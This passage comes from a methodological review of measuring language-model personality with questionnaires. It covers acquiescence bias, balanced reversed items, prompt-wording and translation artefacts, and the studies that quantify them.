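| 25% | 3.80 |
| 50% | 3.20 |
| All | 2.00 |

Only the balanced scale removes all of the bias. A few reversed items remove only part of it. The two scales of Plisiecki and colleagues have 4 reversed items out of 24, which leaves two thirds of the bias in the score.

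A report should always give the bias next to a balanced score. A person who averages 3.2 on the forward-keyed items and 2.8 on the reversed ones also scores 3.2, with a bias of zero. That person gave moderate answers, whereas the model agreed with nearly everything and hardly distinguished between opposite statements.

Since F and R must both lie between 1 and 5, the trait estimate's distance from 3 and the size of the bias can't add up to more than 2. For example, a bias of 1.2 confines the trait estimate to between 2.2 and 3.8. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, but its answers contain no information about the trait, so it would be wrong to call the model moderate.

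### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary. Each model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO in separate conversations, with no persona and with random sampling switched off. The researchers compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed, so the inventory is close to balanced.

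For each trait, the researchers correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with a high F also have a high R, and the correlation is positive.

| Trait | All 56 models | Without the 5 models that gave one number throughout | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
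| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlation ρ converts into a share of variance. Write σθ² for the variance of the trait across respondents and σb² for the variance of the bias. If the two are independent and the noise is small, F and R each have a variance of σθ² + σb². Their covariance is σb² − σθ², because the trait enters them with opposite signs. Therefore

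ρ = (σb² − σθ²) ÷ (σb² + σθ²)

and adding 1 to both sides and halving gives

(1 + ρ)/2 = σb² ÷ (σb² + σθ²)

The right-hand side is the share of the variation that comes from bias. For extraversion it is (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, bias made up 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Noise moves ρ toward zero and the share toward one half, so the true contrast between models and people is probably slightly larger. Without the five models that always gave the same number, the models' share is still 78 to 87%.

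### What the share leaves open

The bias share is the part of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the part of any one model's score. Suppose three models all have a trait level of 4 and biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward means are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their reversed means are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The correlation between these means is 1 and the bias share is 100%, yet all three models describe themselves as extraverted and get a balanced score of 4.

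This could easily happen with real models, since developers train them on similar text and aim for a similar helpful character. A high share might then mean the models are alike rather than that their answers lack content.

The trait estimates count against this explanation for the panel as a whole. Meyer and colleagues report that the models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. If all of them had described themselves as very agreeable and very calm, the clusters would have been far from it. But a model with a large bias gets an estimate near the midpoint whatever its disposition, so clustering among such models is weak evidence. The least biased models provide a fairer test, because their estimates could have differed more from the midpoint.

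The same distinction affects what Meyer and colleagues infer about social desirability. They argue that a tendency to give socially approved answers would appear as trait variance, and they found little trait variance. That holds if models differ in how strongly they favour such answers. If all models favoured them equally, their average trait level would change but the variance would not.

### Proprietary models

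The ten proprietary models were three from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok, all tested in April and May 2026. Their forward and reversed means also correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open models, and ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

They were less biased than the open models, and the difference was significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028). Their typical bias was about the same size as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. Size alone helped little among the open models, where the correlation between the amount of bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was only −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

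These models show a bias of roughly human size and a positive correlation, which together imply that they differ little in the trait. Trait differences account for about five to ten times as much variance as bias among people, but for less than half of the total variance among the proprietary models. Ranking the ten models by agreeableness would therefore reflect bias more than agreeableness, although any one model's balanced score may be no more distorted than a person's.

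Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, reasoning that averaging removes noise. By this standard, the proprietary models are clearly more biased than people. But when thousands of people are averaged, those who lean high and those who lean low also cancel out, so the comparison understates human bias.

### Why internal consistency falls on balanced scales

To study internal consistency, the researchers added 24 risk-taking instruments, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study, to the five personality scales. The resulting 29 instruments included questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A lottery problem counts as reversed if its risky option has the opposite label or position, so that a preference for "B" isn't mistaken for a preference for risk. The instruments ranged from fully forward-keyed to fully balanced.

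Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. Alpha was sometimes negative, falling to −0.52 on one behavioural task.

The equation shows why. After the flip, the bias adds b to every forward-keyed answer and subtracts b from every reversed one. Two items with the same keying therefore move together because of the bias, and two items with opposite keying move apart. The trait moves all of them together. On a long scale, the average covariance between items is about

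σθ² + (1 − 2p)²σb²

When no items are reversed, differences in bias between models raise the average covariance between items just as differences in the trait do, so a high alpha could reflect either. When half the items are reversed, the bias cancels out of that average and only the trait contributes. If models hardly differ in the trait, the average covariance is then close to zero and alpha is low.

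Negative values arise because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs of items keyed in opposite directions than in the same direction. Ten items, five keyed each way, form 25 opposite pairs and 20 matching ones, so bias alone gives a negative average.

The pattern barely depended on how the researchers asked the questions. They tried ten conditions, varying whether a model could see earlier items, how they read its answers, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was similar for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

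In people, the correlation was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on balanced ones. The decline in people's consistency suggests that reversed items lower it somewhat even when respondents pay attention to content, because these items measure the trait slightly less well or in a slightly different way.

A low alpha has the same limitation as the variance share. It shows that models don't differ consistently in the trait, which would also be true if they all had the same level of it.

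This account can be consistent with the results of Contreras, where every scale had an alpha of at least 0.93 even though about half of the item pool was reversed. Contreras aligned each item by the direction in which it moved with the others in a factor analysis. If models tended to agree with everything, reversed items would move with the forward-keyed ones and this method would leave them unflipped, so the bias would raise alpha instead of lowering it. But the bias can't explain everything in that study, because a single habit of agreeing should produce one general factor. Contreras found five, and the scale for guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four.

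### How item choice can manufacture a profile

The model with averages of 4.4 and 4.0 scores as an extravert or an introvert depending on which items the questionnaire includes. A researcher can cause this unintentionally, because shortening a questionnaire to its clearest items may remove most of the reversed ones. The GAD-7 has no reversed items even at full length.

Meyer and colleagues computed two profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items and one from reversed items, on 14 instruments that had both. The average absolute bias between the two profiles was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models, with a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. Some models came close to human stability, but the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially with the choice of items.

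The gap was larger for risk instruments (0.51) than for personality instruments (0.30). This matters for safety evaluations because a model that leans toward low answers would look cautious on a questionnaire whose items all describe taking risks, and reckless on one whose items all describe avoiding them. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data contain more material about personality tests than about risk instruments, which may make the personality answers more consistent.

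The gap on one of the risk tasks, Decisions from Description, could have another explanation. Respondents choose between gambles with stated odds, and the position of the risky option coincides with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A respondent who takes risks to avoid losses but not to make gains would show a gap even without any bias toward a position.

### Earlier evidence that models agree with everything

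In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The researchers gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online.

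Their index of agreement is the mean score on forward-keyed items minus the mean score on reversed items after the flip. In the notation above, this is F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2b. The index was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, so the biases were 0.75 and 0.3 points. The average index for people was close to zero. GPT-4's index was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

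In a separate experiment with personas, Sühr and colleagues obtained alphas between 0.70 and 0.94 from the same three models, although the answers fitted the questionnaire's structure badly. The human answers also missed the usual standard for fit when the researchers assumed a single factor per trait. Assuming three subfactors per trait brought the human answers close to that standard, but improved the fit for only one of the models, in one of the two prompt formats.

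In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned 176 two-option opinion questions into yes-or-no questions that suggested the first answer. For example, a question about whether the US was more united or more divided became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Acquiescence should make the first answer more common.

The change ranged from −11.9 percentage points for the base version of Llama 2 13B to +18.5 for Solar, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B. It was significantly positive in six of the nine models, significantly negative in one and unclear in two. The paper concludes from all five kinds of bias it covers that models do not respond as people do, but on acquiescence most of the models moved in the human direction.

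The size of the change is harder to interpret. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the suggestive wording raised the first answer by 5.5 points, while three kinds of spelling error in the same set of questions lowered it by 12 to 29 points. Since the model reacts so strongly to spelling errors, it may be reacting to any change in the text.

### Does "no" win?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected to phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" because a "yes" to them is ambiguous. Braun asked five models nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two answers, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

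In English, when the neutral question was reworded as a plain yes-or-no question, all five models chose the second answer, which was now "no", 31 to 203% more often. GPT-4o chose it in 2,145 of 3,394 answers, up from 1,265. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The counts support only part of this conclusion. For each version, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second answer to the neutral question. That works for "Do you agree?", where "no" stands for the second answer, but in "Do you disagree?" it stands for the first. All five models answered "no" to that version less often than they had chosen the first answer to the neutral question.

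The two opposite questions work like a forward-keyed and a reversed item. If a model's answers depended only on the content, it would answer "yes" to one as often as it answered "no" to the other, so its two "yes" rates would average 50%. The table applies this to Braun's English counts.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Lean toward "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
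| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | +13.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | +10.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.9 |

By this measure, four models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o leans toward neither word. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" is a double negative, so some of the lean may come from models misreading the question.

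Under every English wording, the models accepted the suggested answer less often than they had chosen it in the neutral version. This is evidence against acquiescence in the usual sense. But the neutral version named that answer first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the baseline.

More recent evidence suggests that the direction of the lean varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

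### A scoring error that looked like agreement

Anyone using reversed items needs to know whether the stored answers have already been flipped. The first version of *Plausible but Not Valid*, which had 37 models answer a work survey as real Lithuanian employees, got this wrong. It reported that GPT-5.4 mini agreed with statements more than people did by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores, but the corrected figure is 0.21.

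Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) explain the error in a follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*. Their original index of agreement was F − R. By the equations above, this difference equals 2(θ − m), so the bias cancels out, leaving only the trait. Someone who agrees with every statement gets zero, while someone who answers according to the content gets a large value.

In addition, the human answers to reversed items had been stored after the flip and the models' answers before it. For people, the index was therefore F − (6 − R), or 2b, which is usually small. For the models it was 2(θ − m), which was large because they had followed the content of the items, so answering reversed items correctly made them look like yes-sayers.

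GPT-5.4 mini and the human respondents largely agreed on "I usually resist new ideas", with average answers of 1.97 and 1.86. They appeared to disagree because the human scores in the data file were already reversed, so that a high value meant openness to change. This made the human average 4.14. Correcting the reversed items moved GPT-5.4 mini from first place to tenth in the study's ranking of models by similarity to people.

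With a correct index, the models agreed slightly more than people, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average. The shift was positive for 29 of the 37 models and ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The models were playing employees, so these figures may not match their bias when they answer without a role.

The audit also found that forward-keyed and reversed items correlated negatively within each of the 31 models it tested for this, as they do in people. This is consistent with the positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found between models. If a model has the same bias whichever employee it plays, the bias adds a constant to every set of answers and doesn't affect the correlation within that model, which then reflects only the differences between the roles. A negative correlation within one model shows that the model reads reversed items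 as reversed, but not that its answers are unbiased.

### What might cause the bias

Sühr and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could be the cause, since human raters may prefer models that agree with them. That should push models toward agreement, but the bias in the 56-model study ran in both directions, so simple agreeableness is unlikely to explain the differences between models.

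The bias is also unlikely to be random error, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one type of instrument, such as personality inventories. It was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so researchers can't use a bias measured on one kind of instrument to correct scores on another.

All 56 models had been through post-training, but Tjuatja and colleagues also tested three base models. Suggestive wording moved Llama 2 13B toward "no" and the 7B and 70B versions toward "yes", so leanings in both directions can exist before post-training. Their questions had two options and no rating scale, so this leaning may not be the same as a leaning toward one end of a scale.

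Post-training could still make models generally more likely to agree with statements. In the comparison by Plisiecki and colleagues, it raised agreement both with statements about distress and with statements about calm. A shared tendency to agree, combined with leanings specific to each model, would fit most of the evidence.

The term b also combines two different habits. A model may favour agreement, or it may favour the number 5 or the end of the list where 5 appears. On a scale where 5 always means "strongly agree", the two habits produce the same answers.

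### Writing reversed items and knowing what they miss

A good reversed item describes the opposite pole in positive terms, because language models handle negation unreliably. For example, "I keep my cool" is a better counterpart to "I worry about things" than "I do not worry about things". But negation does not explain the results of the 56-model study. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reversed items containing negation, the correlations between forward and reversed means changed by no more than 0.08. One of their risk questionnaires, the Barratt scale, has explicit negation in only 1 of its 30 items.

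A harder problem is that the two items in a pair may not be exact opposites. Someone may enjoy company and still prefer to stay in the background, but the equation counts agreement with both statements as bias. Researchers can check for this by giving the items to people. If people who read carefully also tend to agree with both items in a pair, the items are at fault, and the average human bias is a better zero point than the middle of the scale. Matching the items in topic and strength also helps, since a mild forward-keyed item would not balance an extreme reversed one.

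Models may do somewhat worse on reversed items than on forward-keyed ones. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the distribution of the models' answers was slightly further from the human distribution on reversed items (p = 0.01).

Reversed items can't detect role-playing or socially desirable answers. Both kinds of answer reverse when the item is reversed, so their whole effect appears in the equation as part of θ.

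They also do not detect a preference for the middle. A model that answers 3 to everything has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of zero, just like a careful respondent with a moderate trait. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, this kind of error was larger than the lean toward agreement. On average, the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. Researchers therefore need to look at the spread of the answers as well as F and R.

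### Flipping the scale on half the items

Writing good opposites takes work, and some established questionnaires have no reversed items. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, which they did not test. The researcher keeps the items as they are and reverses the response scale on half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree" on those items and 5 means "strongly disagree". Reversing the scale on every item did not help in their study, because the bias still moves all the answers in the same direction.

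Whether the half-flip would work depends on which habit the model has. Split b into a lean toward agreement, a, and a lean toward high numbers, n. After converting all answers so that 5 means "strongly agree", the expected means on a 1 to 5 scale are:

| Items | Usual scale | Flipped scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | θ + a + n | θ + a − n |
| Reversed | 6 − θ + a + n | 6 − θ + a − n |

If all items are forward-keyed and half are on each scale, the average is θ + a, so the preference for high numbers cancels out but true acquiescence stays in the score. The half-flip would therefore help with a model that favours the number 5, but not with one that agrees with everything.

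A questionnaire that fills all four cells can estimate all three quantities. The estimate of n is half the difference between the columns, the estimate of a is the average of the four cells minus 3, and the estimate of the trait is 3 plus half the difference between the rows.

If a model keeps using 5 for "strongly agree" after the labels are flipped, its answers will look like a preference for certain numbers. Before relying on the method, researchers could test the flipped scale on a few statements with obvious answers, such as "Paris is in France", and check that the model chooses 1.

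## Rewording the items and the instructions

A paraphrased item keeps the meaning of the original, so a model should give it the same answer, whereas a reversed item should get a different one. If a model gives "Is talkative" a 4 and "Often talks a great deal" a 2, at least one of those answers depends on the wording rather than on how talkative the model is. Researchers can test the instructions and the answer options in the same way.

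A paraphrase test reveals an error when the model's answer changes, but an answer that stays the same can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item passes every paraphrase test.

### Writing and checking paraphrases

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3 235B, to write 100 versions of every item in the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Two of the researchers then checked and improved the rewordings. Schwager and colleagues later reused four randomly chosen versions of each item. Their versions of "Is talkative" were "Has a lot to say", "Has a tendency to talk extensively", "Often talks a great deal" and "Is often chatting".

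Having a lot to say is close in meaning to talking "extensively", but a shy person can have a lot to say without talking much. Talking "extensively" also sounds like a mild criticism, so a respondent who wants to look good might reject that version and accept the original.

Researchers can give the original item and its paraphrase to the same people and compare the answers. Large differences would rule the paraphrase out, but similar answers wouldn't prove that the two versions mean the same thing, especially to a language model. A smaller problem is that Qwen3 235B, which wrote the paraphrases, was also one of the models that Tosato and colleagues tested, and its own phrasing may suit it better than it suits the others.

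Schwager and colleagues point out that perfectly equivalent prompts would defeat the purpose, because a model would answer them identically and there would be nothing to measure. They instead use versions that researchers might realistically use. That seems the right standard, since the practical worry is that another careful researcher would have obtained a different score.

### Five personas, 625 prompts each

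Changing one part of a prompt can show that this part affects the answers, but not whether the effect is large compared with what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Schwager and colleagues therefore varied five parts of the prompt together, only one of which should have affected the answers.

| Part of the prompt | What varied | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Five different people | Yes |
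| Persona wording | Five descriptions of the same person | No |
| Task instruction | Five ways of asking for a rating | No |
| Item wording | The original item and four paraphrases | No |
| Option symbol | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5 | No |

The personas came from a public collection of invented Americans. One of them, Antonia Crockett, is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. Combining all the variations gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each persona and item. With five personas and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, each model received 137,500 prompts, plus those for the Short Dark Triad. The 13 instruction-tuned models came from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers switched reasoning off.

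Some of the supposedly equivalent versions may not be equivalent. One instruction tells the model to "respond in a way that matches your description", which strengthens the role. Another illustrates the task with a question about liking to spend time with others, which is itself about extraversion. A model could reasonably answer a little differently under these two instructions, although Schwager and colleagues call the instructions equivalent almost by definition.

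The persona descriptions, which the researchers reworded themselves, stray further from their original meaning. In one version, Antonia's habit of putting off financial reviews becomes "financial struggles" and "economic pressure", which might well make a person more anxious. But rewording the persona was among the changes that affected the answers least, so differences in meaning can't fully explain why some parts of the prompt mattered more than others.

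### Measuring how far the answers move

Schwager and colleagues used token probabilities, so each answer was a set of five probabilities, one per option. They compared two such sets with the *1-Wasserstein distance*. This is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. On a five-point scale,

W₁ = Σ |F_A(j) − F_B(j)|, for j = 1 to 4

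where F(j) is the probability of answering j or lower. The table works through two invented prompts.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under prompt A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability under prompt B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| This option or lower, A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |
| This option or lower, B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
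| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.80. The mean answer is 3.8 under prompt A and 3.0 under prompt B, so here the distance equals the change in the mean. The distance can be larger than that change but never smaller. For example, if a model always answers 3 under one prompt and splits evenly between 2 and 4 under another, the mean stays at 3 but the distance is 1.

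For each persona and item, the researchers averaged this distance over all pairs of the 625 prompts. On the Big Five Inventory, the averages ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3 3B to 1.05 for Qwen3 0.6B, and 11 of the 13 models were below 0.75. Switching between equivalent prompts therefore moved the answers by about half a step to one step on the scale. The averages were higher on the Short Dark Triad for all but one model. Larger models gave steadier answers in the Llama and Qwen families, but in the Ministral and Gemma families the smallest model was the steadiest.

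These figures describe single items. Averaging the items of a trait partly cancels out movements in opposite directions, so the trait scores may have moved much less.

In almost all the models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. The sensitivity to symbols resembles the label effects found in multiple-choice tests. A researcher who paraphrases only the items is therefore likely to miss the larger sources of error.

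### The artefact share

To compare these effects with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues divided up the variation in a model's answers to each item. Write d for the distance between two prompts and N for the number of prompts, here 3,125. The total variation is

SS_total = (1/N) × Σ d², over all pairs of prompts

They then repeated the calculation within each group of prompts that share, say, the same instruction, and added up the results to get SS_within. If the instruction matters a lot, prompts with the same instruction get similar answers and SS_within is small. The share of variation that the instruction explains is

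R² = (SS_total − SS_within) ÷ SS_total

The *artefact share of explained variation* compares the four parts that should not matter with the persona:

artefact share = sum of the four artefact R² ÷ (that sum + persona R²)

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation in the answers to an item, the instruction 15%, the option symbols 8%, the item wording 5% and the persona wording 2%. The last four are artefacts and add up to 30%, so the artefact share is 30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%. The other 50% of the variation comes from combinations, such as an instruction that matters only with Roman numerals, which the artefact share leaves out.

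The share compares four influences combined with one, so it can exceed 50% even when the persona is the strongest single influence, as it is in the example. If all five were equally strong, the share would be 80%. But a researcher who uses a single prompt has to choose an instruction, a set of symbols and both wordings at once, so the combined effect is the main concern.

For most models and most items, the artefacts had a larger effect than the persona. The persona's effect grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters some Big Five items had an artefact share above 50%. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

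Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on how much the personas say about the traits. Antonia's love of yoga gives few clues about whether she would manipulate a colleague, so even a model that played her perfectly might answer the dark-trait items much as it would for the other four personas. If the descriptions had named the trait, the artefact share would probably have been far lower, even with the same artefacts. The share therefore describes a particular combination of model, questionnaire and personas.

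It also needs adapting when a model answers as itself, since there are no personas to compare. Differences between models could be used instead. If switching between two reasonable instructions changes a model's extraversion score by more than the typical gap between models, ranking the models by extraversion means little.

### Steady because the model ignored the text

The smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, gave nearly the same answers when some parts of the prompt changed. Schwager and colleagues interpret this as a failure to process those parts, because the persona also had almost no effect on the answers. The option symbols accounted for most of the explained variation.

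A paraphrase test therefore needs a companion test in which the meaning changes, such as one with a reversed item or a clearly different persona. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the model is ignoring the text. The tests show robustness only if the answer changes with the meaning and stays the same under paraphrase.

### How far the findings reach

The study covers only small models, and its token-probability readout can exaggerate instability, as Hua and colleagues found. Schwager and colleagues reply that Qwen3 8B and 14B gave at most about 2% of their probability to tokens outside the options, yet their answers still shifted as much as those of other models. This rules out such tokens as the cause of the instability in those two models, but it doesn't show how stable their answers would be in free text.

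The probabilities can also change without changing the recorded answer. If a model gives option 4 a probability of 60% under one prompt and 90% under another, a researcher who always takes the most likely option records a 4 both times. But when the top two options are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can change the recorded answer.

Schwager and colleagues had no human comparison group, and people also react to changes in wording and format. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) included one. It worded the items of a personality scale in three ways and found that models and people clearly differed in how they understood the scale's core meaning. Models' scores also varied a lot when the test was repeated, without the stability that people show.

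### PERSIST: more wordings and larger models

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli had already warned that personality scores depend on the prompt. Tosato and colleagues used their PERSIST test framework to measure how much the scores vary and whether larger models, reasoning or a record of the conversation make them steadier. The study's summary mentions 25 open models, but its methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models used only in the reasoning experiment. The models gave more than two million answers across 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrase settings.

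The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. It was lower in larger models, but stayed above 0.3 on the five-point scale even in those with over 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is noticeable on one item, but the average of nine such items would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 if their errors were independent.

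Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could show up in use as sudden, dangerous changes in behaviour. But with a standard deviation of 0.3, three standard deviations are less than one step on the scale. Some items may be much less stable than the average, but the figure alone doesn't support so strong a warning.

The improvement with size may also be partly an illusion. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, sometimes beyond the usual human range. The researchers point out that answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

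#### Question order and paraphrases

Changing the order of the questions shifted the scores considerably because the models answered all the questions in a single conversation. With a new conversation for each item, shuffling makes no difference, but paraphrasing is necessary because wording can still affect the scores.

Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, but there was no clear difference in the 19 smaller models. Perhaps large models are more sensitive to small differences in meaning between the paraphrases. If so, different answers to "Has a lot to say" and "Is talkative" would be justified, and some of the measured error would come from the paraphrases themselves. Similarly, Schwager and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B was more sensitive to item wording than smaller models in its family.

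Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaires to suit language models. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". These are new items rather than paraphrases, since a cheerful critic could agree with the second but not the first. The answers varied about as much as on the original questionnaires, so the instability isn't just due to the original items describing human lives.

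#### Reasoning and conversation history

Reasoning made the answers less consistent. In the GPT-OSS models, answers varied more as the amount of reasoning increased, and in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, they varied more with reasoning than without it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. In the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning also generally raised the probability of the final answer, so the models looked more certain even though their answers were less consistent.

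Unlike most of the study, this experiment used random sampling, because reasoning models work poorly without it. Randomness can change the outcome at many more points in a long chain of reasoning than in a one-number reply. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from this randomness, which repeated runs can average out, rather than from greater sensitivity to question order.

With paraphrased items, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation greatly increased variation in the models below 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger ones. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but a signed-rank test on four models cannot produce a value below about 0.06. The test must have used smaller units, such as questions, so the result is weak evidence about large models in general. The larger models may also have varied less because they were sticking to their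 earlier answers.

*Stable Personas* (2026) measured how self-ratings drift within a conversation, while PERSIST measured their spread across different wordings and orders. In *Stable Personas*, models played characters in long conversations and rated themselves along the way. Between the sixth and the eighteenth turn, the average self-rating changed by no more than 0.20 points, whether the character had the trait at a high, moderate or low level. This stability is compatible with the spread in PERSIST, because a model's ratings can hold steady throughout a conversation and still start from a different score when the questions change.

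In *Stable Personas*, observers' ratings of the high-level characters fell, a change that did not appear in the self-ratings. The ratings fell by 4.0 points when the prompt used the original description of the character, by 3.7 when it used a paraphrase and by 2.7 when it gave the description as ratings on a scale. Here, too, paraphrasing made less difference than changing the format.

### Translation as a strong form of rewording

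Translation replaces every word of a questionnaire but is meant to keep its meaning. It is a much harsher test than paraphrasing within one language, because the model learned each language from different texts. Translators can check their work by having someone else translate it back into the original language, but this catches large mistakes more easily than shifts in tone or strength.

*Cultural bias or universal traits?* (2026), a study in Royal Society Open Science, gave the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. As PCWPlus reports in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, all five answered in English and Chinese, and Le Chat also in French. The researchers ran each test 30 times, for a total of 330 completed questionnaires. Changing only the language could alter the personality profile considerably.

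According to *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), a report by RedUSERS, the profiles did not reflect how people think in the countries where the chatbots were made, so a Chinese model doesn't simply have a "Chinese" personality.

Running each test 30 times separates the effect of language from chance, but not from the choice of translation. If the Chinese version of an item is worded slightly more strongly than the English one, all 30 runs will contain the same difference. With several translations into each language, researchers could see whether scores differ more between languages than between two Chinese versions. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a broader design by Huang and colleagues (not the Huang cited on moral dilemmas), who varied the instruction, item wording, language, option labels and order across 2,500 configurations.

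A change in scores between languages can also reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Nature Human Behaviour in which Chinese prompts led to answers that paid more attention to relationships and context, while English prompts led to more individualistic and analytical ones. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) covers a study which found that Claude uses more polite phrasing and shows greater warmth in Arabic. If a model really treats Arabic speakers more warmly, a questionnaire that gave the same warmth score in every language would miss that difference.

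Whether a language effect counts as an artefact therefore depends on the claim. English and Chinese are equally valid languages for testing a claim about the model in general, and if the scores differ greatly, no single score is adequate. The Chinese score is the relevant one for a claim about how the model will behave with Chinese-speaking users. Researchers could compare that score with the model's ordinary conversations in Chinese to check whether it reflects more than the translation.

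### What averaging removes

Averaging over several wordings reduces the errors that differ between them. On a long scale, rewording the instructions can help more than rewording the items, because an instruction can shift every item at once, while errors from the wording of individual items already tend to cancel out.

Let w be the standard deviation of an item's answer across wordings, and v the standard deviation of the whole trait score across instructions. If a scale has n items, each in K wordings, and the researcher repeats it with J instructions, the error variance of the average is roughly

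w²/(nK) + v²/J

provided that the errors are independent and the same K wordings appear under every instruction. Take ten items with w = 0.5 and v = 0.3. With one wording and one instruction, the standard deviation of the error is 0.34. Using 100 wordings of each item reduces it only to 0.30, whereas keeping one wording and using five instructions reduces it to 0.21. The numbers are invented, but when instructions matter more than item wordings, a researcher gains more from varying the instructions.

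Balanced scales remove part of v. They cancel an instruction's effect on general agreement, but not its effect on how strongly the model plays a role.

Averaging across versions can't remove an error that all the versions share. If every wording encourages the socially approved answer, the average will be biased toward that answer too. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a role that all the prompts assign, or a tendency to agree that is common to all the versions, as with the parallel item forms in the two-process study.

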